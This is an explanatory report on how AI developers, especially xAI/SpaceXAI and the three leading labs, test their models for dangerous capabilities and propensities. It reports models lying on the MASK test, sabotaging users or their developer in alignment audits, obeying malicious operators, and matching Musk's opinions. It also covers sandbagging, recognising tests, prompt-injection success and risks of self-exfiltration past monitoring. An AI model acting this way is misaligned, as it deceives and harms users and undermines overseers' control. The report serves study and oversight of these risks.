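# In-house safety testing at Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese AI developers

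## What in-house safety testing involves, and how the three leading labs do it

In-house safety testing is the work an AI developer does to find out whether its own models could help cause severe harm or tend to behave dangerously, ideally before anyone outside the company can use them. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or automate AI research faster than people can supervise it. They also test whether the model deceives its users.

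Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models respectively, do most of the in-house safety testing that the public can see. These leading labs are the usual standard for judging other developers, including xAI, Meta, Mistral in France, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The three labs hold the top three places in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Developers differ in how much they publish and in their testing capacity, meaning the people, skills, tools, computing power and authority they have for testing their own models for serious risks.

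A model's abilities and tendencies need separate tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by working out why a virology experiment failed. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as deceive or flatter. In an ordinary chat, a model that can write a working cyberattack but refuses may look as harmless as one that tries to help but gets the code wrong.

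In a full testing programme, staff choose which harms to test for, build or buy the tests, draw out everything the model can do, run the tests and check them for errors, compare the results with the company's own thresholds, attack the safeguards, decide on release, and publish their findings. These jobs call for quite different people, and a team that is strong at one can have nobody to do another.

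### Choosing the harms and building the tests

Safety testing starts with identifying threats, which is closer to intelligence analysis than to machine learning. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Its staff drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and in-house specialists, and used rough estimates of expected harm to decide which scenarios mattered most. Google DeepMind called those estimates highly uncertain because there is so little history to go on, so the ranking depends on the quality of its staff's judgement.

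Labs differ in which harms they test for. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes no test of manipulation, while the other two leading labs both tested for it. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants, which calls for behavioural scientists. An ethics committee reviewed the study, which found that the odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt two influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country, and judged that people would still have to direct most of the steps.

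Specialists are hard to replace in building tests. The biology tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.5 include TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts wrote out. OpenAI also gave the test to 12 people with PhDs, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. This baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, because 40% would look poor without it but would beat four in five of the specialists. ProtocolQA, another of the biology tests, has 108 short-answer questions and a baseline from 19 PhDs. A good software engineer could run either test in an afternoon but could not have written the questions.

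Labs can sometimes buy or borrow tests that they cannot write themselves. The Future of Life Institute's tables show that OpenAI used questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and 350 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The virology questions were unpublished, so no model could have learned the answers from the web. Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on tests of designing biological sequences. Google DeepMind developed 50 hacking challenges with an outside partner.

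Tests of AI research ability are different because the best material for them comes from the labs' own work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its research experiments and on 20 problems that had each delayed its senior staff by at least a day. Developers can't buy a test like this, and those with small research operations have fewer such problems to build one from.

Tests also stop distinguishing dangerous models from merely competent ones once nearly every model passes. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in Anthropic's version of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. GPT-5.5 likewise had no room left to improve on OpenAI's professional-level exercises. Anthropic then asked its model to exploit 50 categories of crash in the Firefox 147 browser's code, with half marks for partial control and full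 marks for a complete exploit. OpenAI had its model search for flaws in widely used, hardened software. Writing and grading tasks at that level requires working vulnerability researchers.

### Drawing out what the model can do

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to find it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, more computing time, better prompts or further training. It requires machine-learning engineers and a budget for computing power. One basic step is to test a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals aren't scored as a lack of ability. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic used such models in its biology and AI-research tests. For its hacking tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a Linux computer with attack tools already installed.

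The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge once in 16 runs scores about 6% on a single-attempt measure but 75% on pass@12, because a random draw of 12 of those runs will include the successful one three times in four. An attacker who can retry cheaply is much closer to the pass@12 case than to the single-attempt case.

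Using more computation does not always improve a model's performance, though. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer, and the model did markedly worse in cybersecurity with it. A team that tested only with Deep Think would have underestimated the model's cybersecurity ability.

There is disagreement about how far elicitation should go. A determined attacker might train a model further on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done this with GPT-5.5. It argued that outsiders cannot get the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so a helpful-only version already matches the worst that a misuser could obtain. This reasoning holds as long as nobody steals the weights. OpenAI did train its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on biological and cyber tasks, because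 anyone can download and retrain it. Developers who release their weights, as several outside the leading three do, therefore have a harder elicitation job.

### Running and checking the tests

Safety testing requires engineers who can build secure environments and keep thousands of attempts running, and people who will check the results by reading what the model did. A broken tool can make a capable model look weak. Practical limits also leave gaps in the testing. Google DeepMind dropped two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, because they need internet access. Its staff also screened for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) and read transcripts by hand for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested.

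Much of that checking relies on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic found a bug of this kind when it reviewed Opus 4.7's training. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative.

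The labs test propensities partly through automated alignment audits, in which one model builds scenarios for the model under test and another scores its behaviour. OpenAI also has the new model redo real coding sessions from inside the company, with simulated tool responses. In these reruns, GPT-5.5 acted against what its users or OpenAI intended slightly more often than its predecessors did, but OpenAI saw no high-severity misalignment.

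In biology, testing by people is still the most informative kind, because it gives detail that a benchmark score can't. Red-teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully. Anthropic brought in nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to red-team Opus 4.7, and they scored how much the model helped and how feasible its plans were. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the experts found the model strong at pulling together published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. It was also overconfident about whether steps in a synthesis would work, and it needed a lot of steering to get close to a catastrophic scenario.

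Anthropic had expanded the exercise by the time it launched Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, quotes the main results. The exercise had two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new.

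Those time savings are opinions about what would have happened without the model. An uplift trial measures the difference a model makes by comparing how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without its help. For what appears to be Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists two trials, one on creative biology and one in which PhD-level experts had to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial in a physical laboratory, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the money and the coordination. The trial compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Such a trial needs laboratory space, recruited volunteers and someone who can design a controlled experiment, so it's probably the hardest part of the programme for a small team to copy.

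Organisations outside the developer, called external evaluators, repeat some of this work. For GPT-5.5 they included Apollo Research on deception, SecureBio on biology, the security company Irregular, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. For both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its cards and requires approval before evaluators publish anything from the period before release. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of what evaluators found.

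### From scores to a release

Scores do not decide anything until someone compares them with a safety framework, a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and which results trigger which safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works through capability levels at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection, and Google DeepMind has issued four versions of it since May 2024. Below each critical level it sets an alert threshold as an early warning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). The three labs reached these decisions on the models that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in mid-2026:

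| Risk | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1 uncertain, so protections apply; below CB-2 | High, below Critical | Below alert threshold |
| Cybersecurity | No formal threshold; similar to Opus 4.6 | High, below Critical | At alert threshold, below critical level |
| Automating AI research | Below threshold | Below High | Below alert threshold |
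| Misalignment | Risk "very low" | No formal level; no sign of severe risk | Below alert threshold |

This work depends on the judgement of people who understand both the test and the threat. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it applied the protections required for a model that had. It later put Claude Opus 5 on the same side of both the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that most of it came from red-teaming, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. If MCNAIR is right, a developer without access to people with this expertise cannot reach the same decision by running more benchmarks.

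When a lab relies on judgement, outsiders cannot tell what would have changed its conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never says what score would have crossed the line, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in time. The complaint is stronger for AI research. One reason Anthropic gave for clearing Opus 4.7 was that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects strongly. The two decisions are not directly comparable, because Anthropic revised the threshold between them, as its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows. The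 same report has a section on what could undermine its conclusions, including the chance that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

When a model exceeds a capability threshold, its release depends on its safeguards, which have to be tested by people trying to break them. Those who do this well tend to be security researchers and persistent amateurs, so the labs pay for their help. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that would get the model to answer all five forbidden biology questions in a set. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI also gave the British government's institute prototypes of its safeguards and non-public details of its monitoring system.

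OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra led it to tighten its safeguards. In April 2026 the company had rated GPT-5.5 below Critical because the model could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on hardened real-world targets. Later that year, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated the model more strictly internally and encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of the model). At first, only a group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced cybersecurity work, as OpenAI had announced before the launch.

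Anthropic releases one model under two names, an approach it set out in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains how organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

Safety testers may not have the authority to stop a launch, and without it even a team that tests well can change very little. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

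The last step is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Some companies call it a model card or a preparedness report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 23, 2026) describes the company's full set of pre-release evaluations, red-teaming aimed at biology and cybersecurity, and feedback from nearly 200 early partners. Some of this reporting is now mandatory under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and of any outside evaluators' part in them, by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

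### Who does the work

In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked the developers to name their technical safety teams and give each team's size in full-time equivalents. OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for Safety Systems and Mia Glaese for Alignment. It also listed eight subteams and projects, three of which relate directly to testing (Preparedness, dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations). Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), a frontier red team and safeguards, "and more". Neither company gave team sizes, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank.

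There is no official headcount for the three labs used as the benchmark here, and none of them has told the Institute how many people its safety testing takes. The figures in their cards cover only outside experts and trial participants brought in for particular exercises. The labs presumably have permanent staff as well, because somebody has to find nine biologists, write a scoring guide they can all use, build the model version they test and turn their notes into a decision, and the labs now do this several times a year.

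### Where the leading labs fell short

The leading labs used here as the standard of comparison have had lapses too. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. Fortune went on to report that critics called the eventual card meagre, and that Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert warned that this was dangerous because a version tuned for a particular use can behave very differently from the model it came from. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

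OpenAI and Google had both made promises about publishing safety reports. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), several leading developers committed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. That wording could allow OpenAI's excuse. It is harder to reconcile with Google's conduct, because Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as more than a minor update and accepted that a report was due.

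By 2026 all three labs were publishing cards for their flagship models, and the shortcomings had become narrower. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) leaves most of the detail to a report on the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind also told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor training changes between the tested and released versions, and that the card did not mention them.

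None of the three labs reported a new uplift trial for the flagship models in that review. Anthropic names such trials as part of its general process but left them out for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had mentioned no randomised trial since its card for GPT-5. A trial adds little when a lab already treats its model as dangerous, as Anthropic did for known weapons and OpenAI did at the High level. It would add more at the higher thresholds, which both labs said their models had not reached, and for Google DeepMind, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro below even the alert threshold in biology.

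The timing of OpenAI's external tests is a more serious problem. OpenAI said in the survey that outside evaluators had finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams were already using the model for normal work. A model that writes code inside a lab has access that no member of the public has. OpenAI itself wrote that strong hacking ability could remove an obstacle to a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. It runs a monitoring system that reads the full reasoning of its internal coding agents and flags suspicious actions, but monitoring a model in use is no substitute for finding problems beforehand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no timing for their own external tests, so OpenAI may look worse than they do because it disclosed its timing. The Institute found no developer among the nine that had commissioned outsiders to verify its internal dangerous-capability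 evaluations.

### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything known about in-house safety testing comes from documents the companies choose to publish, a few survey answers and press reports. Five of the nine developers answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

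Google DeepMind was clearly able to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for some weeks in 2025 the public had only a spokesperson's assurance and no results. Readers could not tell how much testing its specialists had done. A detailed model card is evidence of a developer's minimum capacity, since somebody had to recruit those 12 PhDs and mark their answers. A missing card does not show that a developer lacks capacity, because outsiders cannot distinguish an unpublished test from one that was never run.

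## xAI: Grok 4 released without a system card, and the cards that followed

In July 2025, xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build the Grok models, released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a system card. Google had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro a few months earlier. For six weeks, outsiders had only an adviser's assurance that xAI had tested Grok 4 for serious risks. They can now check part of that assurance against the cards xAI has published since.

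### The July 2025 release

Musk and several xAI researchers presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on Wednesday, July 9. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), they showed it solving an advanced maths problem, generating an image of two colliding black holes and giving the Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning the World Series. xAI published no safety results. Earlier that week, a previous version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised.

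Grok 4 soon showed two faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's or the company's views to match them. Nolan reported that xAI described both faults in a statement, changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub. A dangerous-capability evaluation would not have caught either fault, since neither involves weapons or hacking. But a tester asking ordinary opinion questions could have found the second one quickly, so xAI probably did little propensity testing before the release.

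Safety researchers at rival labs publicly criticised the release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible and complained that nobody could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. An anonymous tester on the forum LessWrong reported finding almost no guardrails on the model. Such a test can show that a model doesn't refuse, but only a specialist can judge whether its answers would help someone build a weapon.

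xAI had not publicly joined the White House commitments of 2023. It had, however, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to be transparent about risk assessments and their outcomes. When Fortune asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would appear, the company did not answer.

The only reply on the substance came from Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and is a director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. He disputed the claim that xAI had done no safety testing, writing on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results. If he is right, the charge that xAI had done nothing was false, and the company had at least some people who could run such tests. Marks's questions remained open, because a multiple-choice quiz and a month of expert red-teaming both count as dangerous-capability evaluations. Hendrycks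 did not say which kind xAI had run, how hard its staff had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or whether anyone who could have delayed the launch had seen the scores.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 20, six weeks after the launch. It sorts the tests into abuse potential (such as whether users can trick the model into harmful answers), concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The scores were not obviously reassuring. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failing laboratory experiments with viruses, Grok 4 scored 55% against a human baseline of 22%. xAI's critics had been asking for exactly this sort of number in July, because a score that far above the baseline is a reason to ask what safeguards the model has.

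### The safety framework, from draft to legal document

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its only safety framework was a draft from February, which it had missed its own three-month deadline for revising. The draft covered future models not yet in development. That excluded Grok 4, which xAI had begun training around September 2024, according to a data disclosure at the end of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). xAI therefore had no published rule under which a test result could have held back the model's release.

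xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) replaced the draft on August 20, the same day as the Grok 4 card. It deals with malicious use and with loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes or resists human direction. For malicious use, xAI worked with SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others to identify five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. It then built filters to block conversations that touch on them. For hacking it relied on the model's ordinary refusals, because outside assessments had put its models below a human professional.

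xAI set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a set on biology and chemistry that xAI wrote with SecureBio. It must also lie in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK.

Both conditions concern how the finished product behaves, whereas the leading labs' thresholds mostly concern what a model is able to do. Under xAI's August rules, no virology score, however high, triggers anything by itself. An advantage of this approach is that a refusal rate is easier to check than a judgement about how much a model would help a terrorist. But a limit of 1 in 20 is less strict than it sounds. If each rephrasing of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent,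 and a filter may stop the same question every time, but an average over a fixed set of questions doesn't measure what a persistent person can get from the model.

xAI also left itself a way round the conditions. It wrote that for some kinds of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that only trusted defenders could use, which is close to how Anthropic releases Mythos. The wording is broader than the example, though, and the framework names nobody who would have to approve an exception.

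xAI wrote the December 30 version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53. It adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. The August text had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. The new version assigns the staff responsible for each risk to audit compliance and watch for incidents. It also provides for reviews of benchmark results before deployment, and of risks such as evasion of oversight before xAI uses a model widely inside the company.

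The new version of xAI's main safety policy keeps the two numerical conditions and the sentence promising to add more. Much of the rest is the August text with light editing. In the description of one biology test, a footnote and page number from the older document appear mid-sentence. The error is trivial, but it suggests that few people read the policy closely before xAI published it.

### The MASK threshold

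MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when a prompt gives it a reason to. Suppose a prompt casts the model as the press officer of a company with a faulty product, and a journalist asks about the fault. The tester records the answer, then asks about the product in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what the model believes. The press officer's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions the model answers with a lie.

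Under xAI's limit, a model passes if it lies on fewer than half of the questions. Grok 4 lied on 43% and passed. xAI gave no reason for choosing one half. The company may have fitted the limit to the model, since it published the limit on the same day as the card for Grok 4, which was already on sale and had scored just under it.

Later that August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheaper model for programming, even though its MASK rate of 0.719 was far over the limit. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That is reasonable if MASK measures misleading chat, since programmers rarely ask a coding tool to play roles such as press officer. But xAI had adopted MASK as its test for loss of control. If MASK does measure that risk, xAI had less reason to exempt a coding agent than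 a chatbot, because an agent that runs commands and edits a company's software has more opportunity to cause that kind of trouble.

The rate fell to 0.27 with Grok 4.20 in spring 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests this may be because the model had become better at following instructions. Many of the test's questions effectively instruct the model to play a dishonest part, so its score depends on how it weighs that instruction against others, such as xAI's standing instruction not to deceive users. The test also doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about the question, so a confused model can appear more honest than a well-informed one.

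MASK is still somewhat relevant to control, because people who supervise AI systems rely partly on what the systems tell them, and a model that lies whenever a prompt gives it a motive is harder to supervise. But safety researchers worry most about a model that hides its own aims without being prompted to, which MASK doesn't test for. A model that scored zero could still sabotage its overseers, and a score of 0.6 might only mean that the model plays the role a prompt gives it.

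xAI later changed the grading. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the name that xAI now uses, reports a version called MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. On this version Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, or about 7 lies per 1,000 questions. The correction is sensible, and it suggests that much of what the old test counted was acting. It also means that nobody can compare the new figure with Grok 4.20's 27%, because the company did not publish both gradings for the same model. Grok 4.6, the next release, scored 1.90%, and a model would have to lie about 26 times as often as that to reach the old limit of one half. By then the limit hardly mattered. In the Grok 4.5 card the company called its MASK result a release indicator and not a pass/fail test, although its December framework had made the dishonesty rate a condition of deployment.

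### The Grok 4.20 card

After Grok 4, xAI published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* in September 2025 and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November 2025. xAI described the testing for Grok 4.1 as largely similar to Grok 4's. The eight-page card for Grok 4.20, dated April 7, 2026, is more extensive. It covers refusals, deception, flattery, overconfidence, weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation, and compares many of the results with Grok 4's.

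Most of the dangerous-capability evaluations are public benchmarks that anyone can download or request. xAI ran them on the model before applying its safeguards, so refusals should not have hidden much of its ability:

| Test | What it asks for | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing failed virology experiments | 55% | 54% | 22% |
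| ProtocolQA | Fixing common laboratory protocols | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA | Reading figures from biology papers | 29% | 66% | 77% |
| CloningScenarios | Multi-step genetic cloning problems | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 83% | 90% | 43% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 79% | 91% | none |
| Cybench | Breaking into practice systems | 43% | 53% | none |

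Grok 4.20 matched or beat the human baseline on five of the six tests that had one. xAI's written summary is more modest, and puts the model below the human baseline on CloningScenarios, although the card's table shows it seven points above. Either the table or the summary is wrong, which matters because xAI cites that test in the summary as evidence of the model's limits. xAI reasonably cautioned that specialists in their own narrow field would probably beat the baselines. It also said it had responded to the results by filtering requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge.

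These tests are cheap, and a small team can run them all. Some came from people close to the company. Hendrycks, for example, co-authored the Virology Capabilities Test and AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful tasks. But a score of 91% on WMDP leaves little room to distinguish this model from the next, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. The card reports no uplift trial and nothing like OpenAI's unpublished protocol questions or Anthropic's sessions with biologists.

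xAI measured Grok 4.20's dangerous capabilities only in single-agent mode, but users can also run it as a group of agents that work on a problem together. The group may well be better at long, difficult tasks, in which case the table understates what a paying customer could do with the product.

The worst results came when the model acted on a user's behalf. In ordinary chat, it complied with almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when xAI added known jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests openly malicious multi-step tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, it complied 30% of the time without a jailbreak. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, a third of the attacks succeeded. xAI summed up by saying that the model "refuses most requests" and that the company would look into further protections such as real-time monitoring. Neither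 result violated xAI's framework, because its limit on harmful answers covers only biology and chemistry.

The most informative part of the card is an automated alignment audit, which xAI ran with an internal tool built on Anthropic's Petri. The audit put Grok into scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. These cases tended to involve evidence of something terrible, such as an operator deliberately flooding a village. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9% of audits, and xAI conceded that the model could also have recognized a test without mentioning it.

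When the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributed the increase to better instruction-following, which may also have improved the MASK score. The MASK result therefore looks less like progress on safety, since a more obedient model may lie less on the test and also do more of what a malicious operator wants. xAI deserves credit for publishing the figure. The audit comes closer to measuring loss of control than MASK does, but xAI has set no limit on any of the audit's results.

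The card gives few details about external testing. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and to examine it for deception and scheming. It did not name the evaluators or report their findings, so readers can't tell whether they had the right skills or whether xAI fixed any problems they found before release. xAI also reported no test of whether Grok could automate AI research, a risk for which all three leading labs have thresholds.

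### The argument from stronger rivals

xAI's conclusion about hacking depends on a comparison with other companies. Because Grok 4.20 did not go beyond the best existing models on Cybench, xAI did not believe that it substantially raised the risk. The idea is that what counts is the harm a model adds. A criminal who can already use a better hacking model gains little from a worse one. The facts about ability seem to support xAI here, since Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly all of Anthropic's version of the test and Grok 4.20 only about half of xAI's.

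However, a weaker model that agrees to write an attack is more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. Models should therefore be compared on what they will do for an attacker with their safeguards on. The Grok 4.20 card does not compare Grok with its rivals in this way, though the 30% compliance rate on AgentHarm suggests that the comparison would have been worth making. xAI's case would be stronger if it could point to an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can remove such a model's safeguards and no company can withdraw it.

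The argument also gives developers an incentive to test weakly, because a release appears safer when the team does less to draw out the model's ability. xAI did not say how many attempts Grok had on each Cybench challenge.

The frontier also moves. GPT-6 Astra raised how much hacking ability a follower could call unremarkable, even though OpenAI at first limited who could use it. A rival that released the same ability to everyone could truthfully say that it had not exceeded the frontier, but it would still have given the ability to people who didn't have it before. Any developer except the leader can make this argument, so it can't be the only basis for a release.

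### SpaceXAI's cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model's card is dated July 14, six days later, which is a great improvement on the earlier six-week delay. But SB 53 sets the deadline at deployment, so SpaceXAI was late if the card first appeared on its stated date and no other publication met the requirement at launch. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises a detailed card for every frontier model but gives no deadline.

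The new cards are much longer and have a different purpose. SpaceXAI wrote that the Grok 4.5 card was primarily meant to describe the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The safety section starts on page 19 of 28, after coding, chip design, office work and search. Neither this card nor SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, includes AgentHarm, AgentDojo or an automated alignment audit. Those three tests had produced the worst results in April, and without them nobody outside the company can see whether the problems persist.

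Other testing expanded. SpaceXAI wrote its own set of hacking tasks, HackerBench, which mixes harmful and borderline requests with legitimate ones. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 refused none of the legitimate requests. The April card lacked this comparison, but it carries less weight because SpaceXAI both wrote the test and built the model that did best on it.

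The argument about stronger rivals had become harder to use. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known flaws, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, ahead of Opus 4.8 and less than four points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5. SpaceXAI now argued that the ability was most useful to defenders. That may be true of finding and fixing flaws, but CyberGym measures offensive skill. For Grok 4.6, the company gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model, which is good practice. The company said the evaluators had confirmed its internal findings, but again did not name them.

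Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three times the human baseline given in the April card, but SpaceXAI said the model was below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge. The December 2025 framework has no threshold for knowledge, only the limit on how many restricted questions a model may answer. The company may have revised the framework since, but the card doesn't give a number for the threshold, so readers can't check the claim.

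AI research, which the April card omitted, now has its own section. SpaceXAI built a test from its engineers' daily work, such as repairing training infrastructure and spotting when a model has learned to cheat in training. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% on it, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 52.6%. In a separate exercise, an early version spent five hours trying to speed up its own operation. It worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, and three went into the live product. SpaceXAI clearly has some of the in-house capacity that such tests require, but it presents the results as a selling point. It looks forward to faster progress and sets no level at which it would stop or add protection, whereas OpenAI checks whether such a score has reached its High level.

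The company also began working with a named outside tester, LatchBio, which makes software for biological research. LatchBio gave Grok 4.6 routine biology tasks and others that hid a hazard, for example in a mislabelled file or a virus genome cut into fragments. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that Grok refused 59.2% of the 46 disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model scored above 50% on both. The same model had refused 100% of SpaceXAI's own dangerous biology and chemistry questions. A developer that looked only at its own questions would think the problem solved, even though the best model in LatchBio's comparison failed to refuse about four in ten disguised tasks.

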